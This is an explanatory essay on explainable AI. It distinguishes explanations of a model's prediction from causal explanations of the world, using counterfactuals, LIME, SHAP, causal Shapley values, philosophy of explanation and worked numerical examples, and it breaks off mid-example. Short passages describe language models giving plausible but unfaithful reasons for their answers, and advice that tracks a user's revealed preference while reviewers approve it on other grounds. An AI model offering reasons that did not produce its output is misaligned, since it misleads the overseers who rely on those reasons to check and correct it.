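# Confusing explanations of a model with explanations of reality in human oversight

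## Two questions an explanation can answer

Explainable AI research develops methods for explaining why an AI system produced a particular output, such as a prediction about a loan, an illness or a salary. People who receive these explanations usually want to know whether to trust the output or what to do about it. But a reason why a system predicted something need not be a reason why it is true, and the two are often worded almost identically.

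*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) gives the example of a system that predicts, from a few facts about a man named Tom, that he earns less than £30,000 a year. The system adds that it would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had rented a penthouse apartment. This may be true. People who rent penthouses tend to earn well, a system that learns from salary records can pick up the pattern, and changing that one entry could change the prediction. But the explanation is useless as advice to Tom, because high pay is what lets people rent penthouses. If he rented one, his salary would stay the same, his rent would be much higher, and the system would overestimate his income.

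The same system might also output the statement that it would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had a master's degree. This statement and the one about the penthouse describe the system equally well, but this one could well be good advice too. Tom can't tell the difference from the wording, so he has to rely on what he knows about what determines people's salaries.

### Inputs, outcome and prediction

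Let X be the facts about a person that the system receives as inputs, and let x be their values for one person, such as Tom. Let Y be the real outcome, here what the person earns. The system is a function f, and f(X) is its prediction of Y. Engineers choose f by fitting it to past records that contain both X and Y, so that f(X) is usually close to Y for people who resemble those in the records. This procedure does not require f to copy the process that produced Y. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can make a model accurate without considering causes.

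Someone who asks "why?" about Tom may be asking any of three things:

1. Why did the system give this output? (Why does f(x) have the value it has?)
2. Why is the world this way? (Why does Y have the value it has?)
3. What would happen if someone acted? (What would Y become if someone changed one of the inputs?)

A model-level explanation gives the reason a system produced a particular output. A world-level explanation gives the reason something in reality is so, or what would change it. People can know the cause of a problem without knowing the remedy, or the remedy without the cause. Tom may know that he earns little because his employer is a small charity, but not know what would raise his pay. Doctors sometimes know that a drug works long before anyone knows why the patient fell ill.

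Answering the question about acting requires distinguishing between observing a value and setting it. Setting a variable by outside action is called an intervention, and researchers write it as do(X = x), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Learning that a stranger rents a penthouse is a good reason to raise one's estimate of their salary, so P(Y ≥ £30,000 | penthouse) is high. But moving the stranger into a penthouse does not raise their salary, so P(Y ≥ £30,000 | do(penthouse)) is no higher than it was for them before the move.

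An action can also change f(X) without changing Y. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that uses a system to screen visitors for Covid based on their symptoms. Taking cough drops may get a visitor a better prediction, but it doesn't change whether they are infected. The paper calls a favourable change in the prediction "acceptance" and a favourable change in the underlying state "improvement". When a cardiologist tells a patient that her risk of heart disease is high, and she asks why and what she can do, she is asking about improvement. Carriero and colleagues use this conversation to show that patients' questions are causal, while the usual methods explain f.

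### What people get when they ask for an explanation

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the system to give another output. The sentence about the penthouse is one. The method goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, whose example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who fails to get a loan and learns that the answer would have been yes at £45,000. To find such a sentence a program holds f fixed and searches through possible inputs x′. It looks for the one that makes

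λ(f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible, where t is the output the applicant wanted, d measures the distance between the real input and the altered one, and the program raises the weight λ until f(x′) comes close enough to t. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all the inputs after dividing each by how much that input typically varies in the data. This tends to produce explanations that alter only one or two things, which people find easier to take in. The real outcome Y appears nowhere in the formula.

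Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their explanations describe what a system "believes", and that beliefs need not reflect reality. They give the example of someone who distrusts Capricorns. "If he were not a Capricorn, I would trust him" accurately reports that person's belief but gives no information about Capricorns. They also let the search change each input as though it were independent of the others, arguing that causal models are hard to build and harder to convey to the public. For some purposes this does no harm. If the nearest x′ changes an applicant's race, the applicant has evidence that the decision depended on race, and can complain about it without a theory of how the economy works.

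However, they also wanted their explanations to help people get a better result next time, and the missing causal model matters a good deal for that purpose. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) points out that a counterfactual explanation tells people which feature values would change the result, but not how to reach them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that such explanations assume a change in a feature's value corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant cannot simply add £15,000 to her income. She can change jobs, but that resets her years with her current employer to zero, and those years are quite possibly another input.

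A feature attribution, by contrast, is a set of scores that divides one prediction among the inputs, or features, giving each a positive or negative share. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats this as a narrow decomposition problem, separate from the question of causal effects. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. To explain how a system classifies a particular email, LIME deletes words from it at random to make many variants and runs f on each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum, limited to a few words, to the outputs, with variants closer to the original counting for more. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's medical example, a system predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against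 it. The doctor can then compare the list with what she knows about flu.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the person's inputs one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. Since the size of each step depends on the order, SHAP averages over all orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tom's system estimates the probability that someone earns £30,000 or more. Its average estimate is 0.50, its estimate for Tom is 0.10, and it uses only two inputs, whether the person has a degree and whether they rent a penthouse. If the degree comes first, learning that Tom has none lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.30, and learning that he rents no penthouse lowers it to 0.10. If the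 penthouse comes first, the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.35 and then to 0.10. Averaged over both orders, the missing degree contributes −0.225 and the missing penthouse −0.175, which add up to the whole gap of −0.40.

Every number in that calculation is a prediction or an average of predictions. The calculation doesn't use Tom's salary or anyone else's. Engineers used salaries only earlier, when they fitted f to the records. So the −0.175 describes f, and it may not describe f well. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares methods of this family to simplified scientific models, which are reliable over a limited range and can mislead outside it. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the system computed.

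Language models can also explain their answers in words. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, call these self-explanations. Some models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and most will give reasons afterwards if a user asks. With LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual search, an outside program runs f many times and records how the output responds, whereas stated reasons are more output from the same model. Reasoning text that precedes the answer can shape it, because the model generates the answer with that text in view, but the text may not include everything that shaped the answer. Afroogh and colleagues compare this to a person who explains her choice of seat by the comfort or the light when the real cause was which hand she favours. Her account is plausible, meaning that it convinces a listener, but it is not faithful, because it omits the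 real cause.

If you ask a language model why it estimated that Tom earns under £30,000, it may reply that shop assistants in small towns seldom earn more. That reply is about shop assistants' pay, although the question was about the model.

### Two misreadings

The model-to-world misreading is mistaking a true statement about a system's output for a causal fact about reality. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* (Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues), an article in SHAP's documentation co-written by SHAP's creator, describes an imaginary company that predicts which subscribers will renew. SHAP shows that a larger discount goes with a lower predicted chance of renewal. A manager could easily conclude that discounts put customers off, and stop offering them. In fact, the sales staff give the largest discounts to the customers they expect to lose, and the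 discounts make renewal slightly more likely.

In the world-to-model misreading, a person mistakes a plausible account of the facts for an account of how the system reached its answer. For example, a doctor who sees a tumour on a brain scan that the system has labelled cancerous naturally supposes that the system responded to the tumour. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, shows a scan of this kind on which an explanation tool traced the correct label to the patient's eyeball. The system gave the label without relying on the tumour that made it correct.

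Both mistakes are hard to catch because the person can start from something correct. SHAP does give larger discounts a negative score, and the tumour is there. Rechecking these facts will not expose the error, which lies in the step from f to Y or from Y to f.

### The people who have to check

An AI advisor is a system that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes a decision. An overseer is a person who must check that output and may overrule it. Loan officers, doctors and caseworkers are overseers in this sense, as is anyone whose job is to review a language model's advice before an organisation acts on it. Overseers can make mistakes by approving an output they should have stopped, rejecting one they should have kept, or taking a real-world action that does not help.

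Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, mention applicants who open dummy credit card accounts, which raises their credit scores but not their ability to repay. A loan officer who has read "more accounts would have raised the score" as a statement about what makes people creditworthy will see such an applicant's second application as a real improvement and may wrongly approve it. The officer can also wrongly refuse a loan. If an attribution gives an applicant's age a large negative share, he may decide that age makes this person a bad risk and decline to overrule the system. Afroogh and colleagues note that a model can use age merely to correct other inputs that vary with age, even where age itself has no relationship with default.

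A doctor who mistakes an explanation of a model for an explanation of a disease could harm a patient. Carriero and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts a higher risk of kidney disease for patients who are prescribed insulin, because diabetes leads to both insulin prescriptions and kidney disease, and the model has no record of diabetes. Stopping the insulin would not protect the patient's kidneys and would probably make the patient worse. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a systematic review of models for sepsis, similarly warns that the dose of drugs that raise blood pressure may simply reflect how ill the patient already is.

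A doctor who expects attributions to make causal sense can also reject a sound prediction. In the same constructed case, greater age lowers the predicted risk of kidney disease. The model deals only with hospital patients, and older people may be in hospital for many other reasons, so greater age can go with lower risk among these patients and help the model predict. A doctor who rejected the output because the explanation is bad biology would be mistaking an explanation of the model for an explanation of the disease.

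Suppose a system marks a family as high risk, and a caseworker reading the family's file finds two or three good reasons for concern. If the score came mostly from something incidental, such as how often the family had telephoned the office, she would be overconfident if she assumed it was based on the reasons she found and counted it as a second opinion. She could also make the opposite mistake by taking the telephone calls for a cause of the danger and discouraging the family from asking for help.

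Reviewers of a language model's advice are in a slightly different position, because the model supplies well-written reasons along with it. If they can check every premise and step, and are confident that nothing relevant is missing, it hardly matters how the model produced the argument. Few reviewers have time for that. They usually check a few points, find them sound, and trust the rest because the model seems to have thought the matter through. That is a belief about f, and the soundness of those points does not establish it. If the recommendation actually followed a preference that the user had inadvertently revealed in the request, reviewers would approve it for reasons that played no part in it, and might then trust the model with the next case. They can also reject good advice because they find a mistake in stated reasons that the advice never depended on.

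## What philosophers say an explanation of a model explains

The explanandum of an explanation is the thing it accounts for. In Tom's case, it could be either the system's estimate of a 0.10 probability that he earns £30,000 or more, or the salary he actually earns. People can ask "why so low?" about both, and they switch between them without noticing. Philosophers have several accounts of what an explanation has to do, and it helps to apply each one separately to the estimate and the salary.

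### Laws, interventions and contrasts

The modern discussion starts with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which treats an explanation as a deductive argument. Its premises must be true and include at least one general law along with facts about the particular case, and a description of what is being explained must follow from them. For example, the law that copper expands when heated and the fact that someone heated a copper pipe explain why the pipe grew longer.

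A program's output fits this account easily. The rule that the engineers fitted serves as the law, Tom's entries are the particular facts, and anyone with enough patience can derive the 0.10 from them by arithmetic. The rule holds for every input the program could receive, though one could object that a rule governing a single program is hardly a law of nature. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are explainable. They go through four accounts of explanation, including Hempel and Oppenheim's. As Prasetya summarises their argument in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, an explanation does not stop being one because it is complicated on any of the four accounts. A derivation with a billion steps still derives the output, even if it is no use to a loan officer.

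Tom's salary is harder to explain with a law. Hempel later allowed laws that hold only for the most part, so "most shop assistants in small towns earn under £30,000" might explain it, given that Tom is one. But so might "most people who do not rent penthouses earn under £30,000". Critics made the same complaint using a flagpole. One can derive its height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, yet nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, so on their view a system that predicts salaries well comes close to explaining them. Cases like the flagpole are a major reason few philosophers now accept the original account.

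In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward proposes instead that X helps to explain Y if intervening to change X would, in at least some circumstances, change Y. Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but waiting until noon for a shorter shadow doesn't change the flagpole. The intervention must set X regardless of X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and have no connection with anything else that affects Y. By this test, Tom's lack of a degree may well explain his salary and the penthouse does not, although both explain the 0.10.

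Contrastive accounts of explanation start from the observation that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that to explain why P rather than Q, you have to name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. A counterfactual explanation can meet this condition. If Tom asks why the system put him under £30,000 rather than over it, his lack of a degree is a difference of the required kind. But if he asks why he earns less than his sister, it may not be an answer, since she may not have a degree either.

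With a feature attribution, the program chooses what to compare the output with, and the reader may not know what it chose. SHAP compares Tom's 0.10 with the average estimate of 0.50, but he may have wanted a comparison with his colleagues. Mittelstadt and colleagues show how this choice affects explanations of image classification. An explanation tool cannot delete a pixel, so it has to replace it with something. If it uses grey, the grey parts of the picture appear to have had no effect on the output. If it uses a blurred copy, only fine texture appears to matter and the system seems to ignore colour. The picture and the output are the same in both cases, but the first explanation is about why the system gave this output rather than its output for a grey square, and the second is about why it gave this output rather than its output for a blurred copy.

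### An experiment on the program

Changing a program's input is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and an unusually clean one. Suppose an engineer opens Tom's file and types "penthouse" into the housing field. That entry no longer depends on where Tom lives, and the other entries stay the same. Since the program uses only the entries, the change can affect the output only through the housing field. She can also run the program on both versions of the file, which are otherwise identical, while nobody can make that comparison with the real Tom. If the estimate rises from 0.10 to, say, 0.60, the new entry caused the rise. The sentence about the penthouse is then a causal explanation established by experiment.

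It explains only the estimate. Tom's salary doesn't depend on what is in the file, so even typing "master's degree" into it would not raise his pay, even if studying for one would. The two experiments therefore don't test any claim about pay, and anyone who thinks the degree is good advice and the penthouse is bad advice must have learned that somewhere else.

Even when an explanation tool correctly identifies what caused a model's output, that may not be what caused the condition the model detects. People often warn that these tools reveal correlations rather than causes, which is true of some of them. CHAI distinguishes causal tools from non-causal ones, and argues that SHAP and LIME scores do not support a causal reading even of the model. ReX, by contrast, looks for the parts of an image that are sufficient to cause the label. It traced a correct cancer label to the patient's eyeball,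 which caused the label but not the tumour. Using a better causal method to study a model makes statements about that model more reliable.

A person can make the model-to-world misreading even when an input and the outcome are uncorrelated. For example, a loan system can use an applicant's age only to correct its other inputs. Changing the age entry then changes the estimate, although age on its own is uncorrelated with default. A loan officer who concludes from this that age makes people default has made the model-to-world misreading without mistaking a correlation for a cause.

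Sometimes people care about the output itself. A refused loan is an event in the world, and if the bank follows the program automatically, the program caused the refusal. Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compare industry with science on this point. In industry the model itself is usually what matters, and they call counterfactual explanations "perfect guides" to causes in that setting. If the tool shows that a higher income gives a better credit score, then a higher income will give a better credit score. The explanations are "imperfect guides" in science, where the thing being modelled is what matters. A tool may show that weight loss lowers a patient's predicted probability of diabetes even when weight loss would not protect the patient.

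"Perfect" is a little strong even for credit scores, since an applicant who raises their income by changing jobs changes other entries too. Zednik and Boelsen attribute the imperfection in science to the fact that scientific models can be false, which seems too narrow. However accurately Tom's system predicted salaries, the sentence about the penthouse would still mislead him, because living in a penthouse really is correlated with high pay.

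### The model-world table

Afroogh and colleagues set out the possibilities in a table with two rows, for causal and correlational relationships, and two columns, for the model and the world. In slightly plainer words than theirs, it looks like this:

| | Model | World |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Type 1: a tool correctly finds what causes what inside the model | Type 3: a tool correctly finds a cause inside the model, and someone wrongly takes it for a cause in the world |
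| Correlational | Type 2: a tool finds a correlation inside the model, and someone wrongly presents it as a cause there | Type 4: a tool finds a correlation inside the model, and someone presents it as an explanation of the world |

The eyeball example is Type 1, and the penthouse example is Type 3 if Tom acts on it. A case that Afroogh and colleagues mention elsewhere in the paper fits Type 2. A poor explanation of a criminal justice model suggested that the model depended on a person's race, when it probably depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. A reader who then concluded that race makes people commit crimes would be making the Type 4 mistake.

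An experiment can clearly separate Type 1 from Type 2 by changing the input, holding the others fixed, and checking whether the output changes. Types 3 and 4 are much harder to tell apart. They involve the same mistake about the world but differ in what is true of the model. If a loan officer learns that an input he thought was merely correlated with the score actually drives it, his mistake changes from Type 4 to Type 3, but he knows no more about who will repay. Type 4 also often combines a mistake about the model with one about the world, and correcting one can leave the other in place.

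A bigger problem is that the table's right-hand column has no cell for success. If a master's degree raises both the estimate and the salary, the sentence about the degree describes a cause in both the model and the world, and no cell covers that. The table also has no cell for the doctor who supposes that the system responded to the tumour.

It works better to ask separately whether changing a factor in the input would change the output, and whether changing it in reality would change the outcome. For Tom's degree, the answer to both questions may be yes. For the penthouse, it is yes to the first and no to the second. Removing the tumour from the patient would matter a great deal, but removing it from the picture would not have changed the label if the system relied on the eyeball alone. For Tom's shoe size, the answer to both is presumably no. Each of the misreadings consists in answering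 one of these questions with evidence that bears only on the other.

### Whether a model can teach people about its subject

How a model works and how the world works are separate questions, but the answers may be related. A model that predicts well has to use some regularity in the data, and scientists would like to know what it is. There are exact conditions under which a statement about a model also holds for the world. Philosophers disagree about what people need to know, besides the model's predictions, to understand anything about the phenomenon it predicts.

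Mittelstadt and colleagues compare LIME and its relatives to simplified scientific models, using Newtonian physics as their example. Schools teach it and engineers rely on it, although it breaks down at very large and very small scales. Experts who know these limits can use it safely, but lay users who don't may go wrong. LIME, however, simplifies f, which is itself an approximation. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, therefore separates the phenomenon, the model that approximates it, and the explanation that approximates the model. Errors can enter at either step. Oh still thinks such explanations can advance science, as long as scientists treat them as approximate and test the hypotheses they suggest.

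Much of the later literature argues with the answer Sullivan gives in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She begins with a transparent model, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours were its own kind. After enough moves, the board became segregated. This shows how mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they did so in any actual city. Showing that required evidence about why people move house, which came years later and was limited. Until then, the model had what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

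Sullivan's claim is that link uncertainty, more than the opacity of neural networks, is what prevents people from understanding phenomena with them. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network that identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so the link is strong, at least for white skin, which most of the photographs showed.
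- Deep Patient, which predicts a wide range of illnesses from medical records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so that the frequency of tests told the network little. Sullivan infers that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which makes the link to the causes of disease weaker.
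- A network that guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person and a pair consisting of one gay and one straight person, it picked correctly 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape sexual orientation. But they also noted that the network responded to grooming and to the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb.

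The last of these is the model-to-world misreading in a scientific setting, and "link uncertainty" is a good name for what the developers underrated. Because Sullivan's comparison varies the evidence while holding opacity fixed, it can show that evidence matters but cannot show that opacity is as harmless as she thinks.

Zednik and Boelsen reply that link uncertainty is itself a kind of opacity. Scientists may not need to know how a network computes its output, but they do need to know which regularity it tracks, and if they don't, they are missing something about the model. Zednik and Boelsen ask whether a melanoma network responds to signs of melanoma or to something irrelevant that happens to occur with it, such as freckles. This weakens Sullivan's distinction between link uncertainty and opacity, because what dermatologists know about moles would not support a network that responded to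 freckles. Judging the strength of the link therefore requires first learning something about the model.

According to Boge and Mosig's *Put it to the Test* (2025), Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that whether a network provides understanding depends on what one means by understanding. A network that nobody understands can help people find their way around a subject, but it won't explain why things happen, because they don't know which features it uses or how it combines them. Boge and Mosig mostly agree, and give the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 known structures, so it is very closely tied to good evidence, but it doesn't explain why a protein folds the way it does.

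Boge and Mosig think that scientists can find out what a network has learned without finding out how it works. Particle physicists trained a network to tell signals from background noise. Adding quantities calculated from physical laws to its data hardly improved its performance, but when the physicists statistically removed the information about those quantities, its performance collapsed. Evidently the network was already extracting that information, though the experiment did not show how. Boge and Mosig therefore distinguish a narrow sense of explainable AI, which explains the model, from a broad sense, which can also explain whatever in the world makes the model successful. They add that explanations in the broad sense have to be testable, like any other scientific explanation.

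Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan's term misidentifies what scientists are uncertain about. Machine learning models have empirical support from the start, unlike toy models such as Schelling's. Scientists don't know the causal mechanism behind the dependencies the model has found, and Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty". That term describes Tom's case better, because the association between penthouses and pay is real and well supported, and the only open question is what produces it.

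The history of scurvy, which Boge and Mosig tell for a different purpose, suggests that understanding a mechanism matters even to people who already know what to do. The naval surgeon James Lind showed by experiment that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy issued them daily from 1797. The cure then failed from time to time for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody could explain the failures until chemists identified vitamin C.

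Beisbart has since tried to settle the dispute in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, which lists what a person needs to understand why something is so: an explanation that is at least roughly correct, good grounds for accepting it, and the ability to draw conclusions from it. Researchers have trained networks that forecast the weather nearly as well as a leading conventional model, using almost no meteorology. Someone who uses such a network to predict a storm understands why the storm is coming only if the network contains an explanation, and scientists typically cannot tell whether it does. They can still use the network as one tool in a longer investigation, which is mostly what the optimists had in mind. Nobody on either side holds that an explanation of the model is enough by itself, and an overseer with ten minutes for each case has no time for the rest of the investigation.

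### Reasons that justify and reasons that produce

The world-to-model misreading rests on an ambiguity in the word "reason". If a student copies an answer from a neighbour and works out a correct derivation only when the teacher asks about it, the derivation is a good reason to believe the answer but was not the student's reason for writing it down. Mittelstadt and colleagues note a version of this distinction in the computing literature, where two researchers use "explanation" for how a system arrived at a prediction and "justification" for why anyone should believe it.

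A justifying reason supports a conclusion no matter who reached it or how, while a producing reason made a difference to the output. A fact can be both, but it can also be one without being the other. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper *Against Interpretability* gives the example of someone who is asked why they gave an answer and describes their neurons firing. Even if this description is accurate, it doesn't support the answer.

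Zednik and Boelsen confuse the reasons a model made a prediction with the reasons to believe it. They suggest that Deep Patient might predict diabetes because a patient is overweight, "a good reason", or because she is old, "a bad reason". Excess weight is a good reason to expect diabetes whether or not Deep Patient used it, but it explains the prediction only if a different weight would have changed the output. A fact can also justify a prediction without being a cause of what is predicted. A falling barometer is an excellent reason to expect a storm, and a penthouse is a fairly good reason to expect a high salary.

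People confuse the two kinds of reason even in their own case. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. In another experiment, people who had just memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

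The stockings experiment shows a pattern across 52 people, but not which of them would have chosen differently if the pairs had hung in another order. Someone who took the right-hand pair and praised the fabric may have been telling the truth. Nisbett and Wilson also describe a study of job applications that gives better evidence of where the reports come from. Participants read a woman's file and judged her on several qualities. The experimenters varied the facts in the file, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The participants then estimated how much each fact had influenced them, and other people who had never seen the file estimated how much such facts would influence someone's judgement.

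The two sets of estimates were nearly the same. Both were wrong for most of the judgements but right for judgements of her intelligence, where the academic record had the effect anyone would expect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their judgements rather than observe them. They work out a plausible cause using the same general knowledge a stranger would use, and their reports are accurate when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

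Later psychologists thought this claim was too strong. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report quite reliably on what they are attending to if they speak while they are still working, and that their reports are unreliable mainly when they are asked to explain afterwards. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether they report on themselves better or worse than people do.

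The job application study is relevant to overseers however that question is answered. The caseworker who finds good grounds for concern in a family's file is like the people who had never seen the woman's application. She knows what would sensibly lead to a high score. If the system then outputs the same grounds as its reasons, the match does not establish that they produced the score, though it may seem to. A system that generated plausible reasons after the fact would match her grounds just as well.

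## When a statement about a model is also true of the world

A small example with exact numbers shows when a true statement about a model also holds for the world. Suppose that schooling raises people's pay, and that people who earn more spend more on rent. Let C be a person's schooling (the cause), Y their pay (the outcome) and R their rent (the consequence), each measured as a distance from the average. Then let

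Y = 2C + U

R = Y + V

where U stands for everything else that affects pay, and V for everything else that affects rent, such as a taste for penthouses. C, U and V are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. A company has records of schooling, rent and pay for a great many people, and wants a program that predicts pay from the other two.

Schooling alone gives the estimate 2C. Rent helps because R − 2C equals U + V, so an unusually high rent for someone's schooling suggests a high U. Since U and V vary equally, the best guess is that U accounts for half of the excess. The best predictor is therefore

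f = 2C + 0.5(R − 2C) = C + 0.5R

and its average squared error is 0.5. No program that uses only C and R can do better, so none of the difficulties below come from a bad model.

If someone moves to a flat that costs 2 more, f rises by 1 but their pay stays the same. If someone gets 1 more unit of schooling, their pay rises by 2, although the model's coefficient on schooling is only 1. The coefficient is how much f changes when the schooling entry rises by 1 and the rent entry stays fixed. In reality, the extra pay would also raise the rent by 2, so f would rise by 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

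| | Schooling (C) | Rent (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in f when someone raises the entry by 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average difference in pay between people who differ by 1 | 2 | 5/6 |
| Change in pay when an intervention raises the real value by 1 | 2 | 0 |

The coefficients describe a true association in the world. Among people with the same schooling, those who pay 1 more in rent earn 0.5 more on average. The model works because of this association, even though it isn't an effect of rent on pay.

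The coefficient on schooling is also not a fixed fraction of schooling's effect. If rents followed pay more loosely, so that V had variance 3, the best predictor would be 1.5C + 0.25R, although schooling would raise pay by the same amount as before. If the company left rent out, the best predictor would be 2C, and its coefficient would equal the true effect of schooling. In the original example, including rent halves the average squared error but makes the coefficient a worse guide to that effect.

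### Four ways to divide one prediction

For example, suppose a woman named Ann has C = 1 and R = 2. The estimate for her is 2 and the average estimate is 0, so a feature attribution divides the difference of 2 between her schooling and her rent. SHAP reveals the two inputs in each order and averages how much the estimate changes when each input is revealed. But when SHAP has revealed only her schooling, the program still needs a value for her rent, and researchers disagree about where that value should come from.

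Independent sampling draws the hidden input from the whole population. Average rent is 0, so Ann's schooling alone gives an estimate of 1. Average schooling is also 0, so her rent alone gives 1 too. Conditional sampling draws the hidden input from people who share Ann's revealed input. People with her schooling pay 2 in rent on average, so her schooling alone gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. People with her rent have an average schooling of 2/3, so her rent alone gives 2/3 + 1 = 5/3.

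*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes drawing the hidden input from the distribution it would have if someone had set the revealed input by intervention. Setting Ann's schooling to 1 would make her average rent 2, so her schooling alone again gives 2. Setting her rent to 2 would not affect her schooling, so her rent alone gives 1. The last method is do-Shapley, which *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) credits to Jung and colleagues. It also uses interventions but replaces the prediction with the real outcome. Setting schooling to 1 makes average pay 2, and setting rent to 2 leaves average pay at 0.

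| Method | Schooling alone | Rent alone | Both | Score for schooling | Score for rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional sampling | 2 | 5/3 | 2 | 7/6 | 5/6 |
| Causal sampling of the prediction | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal sampling of the real outcome | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With conditional sampling, for instance, schooling raises the estimate from 0 to 2 if it is added first and from 5/3 to 2 if it is added second. The average of these two increases, 2 and 1/3, is 7/6.

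Only do-Shapley gives rent a score of 0 whatever its value. Causal sampling of the prediction still gives it 0.5, because setting someone's rent changes f. A variant that Heskes and colleagues discuss, which always reveals causes before their effects, would also give Ann (2, 0), but only because her rent happens to be exactly what one would expect from her schooling. If her rent were 3, that variant would give (2, 0.5), while do-Shapley would still give (2, 0). The do-Shapley scores would then add up to 0.5 less than the prediction of 2.5, as they should, because that 0.5 is a guess about Ann's pay based on her rent, not an effect of her rent.

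### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling but approximated it with independent sampling, which is easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that SHAP should have been defined with independent sampling. Suppose a program outputs its first input, and its second input is always a copy of the first. Conditional sampling divides the credit equally between the two inputs, even though the program ignores the second. Janzing and colleagues think the scores should describe the effect of changing one input to the program. Such a change leaves the other inputs alone, so they should keep their usual distribution.

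However, independent sampling can pair values that never occur together, and a complicated model's output for a person who could not exist may be meaningless. It also gives an input no credit for effects it has through other inputs. Heskes and colleagues imagine a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature, on two days at 13°C, one in autumn and one in winter. Independent sampling explains both predictions identically, although 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that independent and conditional sampling are sure to agree only when the inputs are independent of one another.

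Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), who include SHAP's creator, hold in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the two methods suit different purposes, because independent sampling is true to the model and conditional sampling is true to the data. To illustrate independent sampling, they trained a model to predict defaults on records from an online lender, then set each applicant's features to the average one by one, in order of their scores. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the scores from independent sampling. To illustrate conditional sampling, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of the genes plus noise. Conditional sampling recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit among correlated genes, while the model had picked out only a few from each group.

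Both results are sound, but neither method identifies causes in general. The loan experiment measured predicted risk, so it could not show whether any applicant had become more likely to repay. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues computed the drug response from the genes, so every gene that mattered had to be a cause of the response, not a consequence. In the records of schooling and rent, rent is a consequence of the outcome, and conditional sampling attributes 5/6 of a point to it even though its effect is zero.

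The terminology makes this easy to miss. Chen and colleagues call scores from independent sampling "interventional", which is accurate for the entries in a file. But a loan officer who reads that an interventional analysis gives rent a score of 1 could reasonably think that somebody had tested what happens when people move house.

### Inputs that help without being related to the outcome

Rent is at least associated with pay. Some inputs improve predictions without having any association with the outcome, and statisticians call them suppressors, because a model can use them to remove noise from another input. Let

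X1 = Y + N

X2 = N

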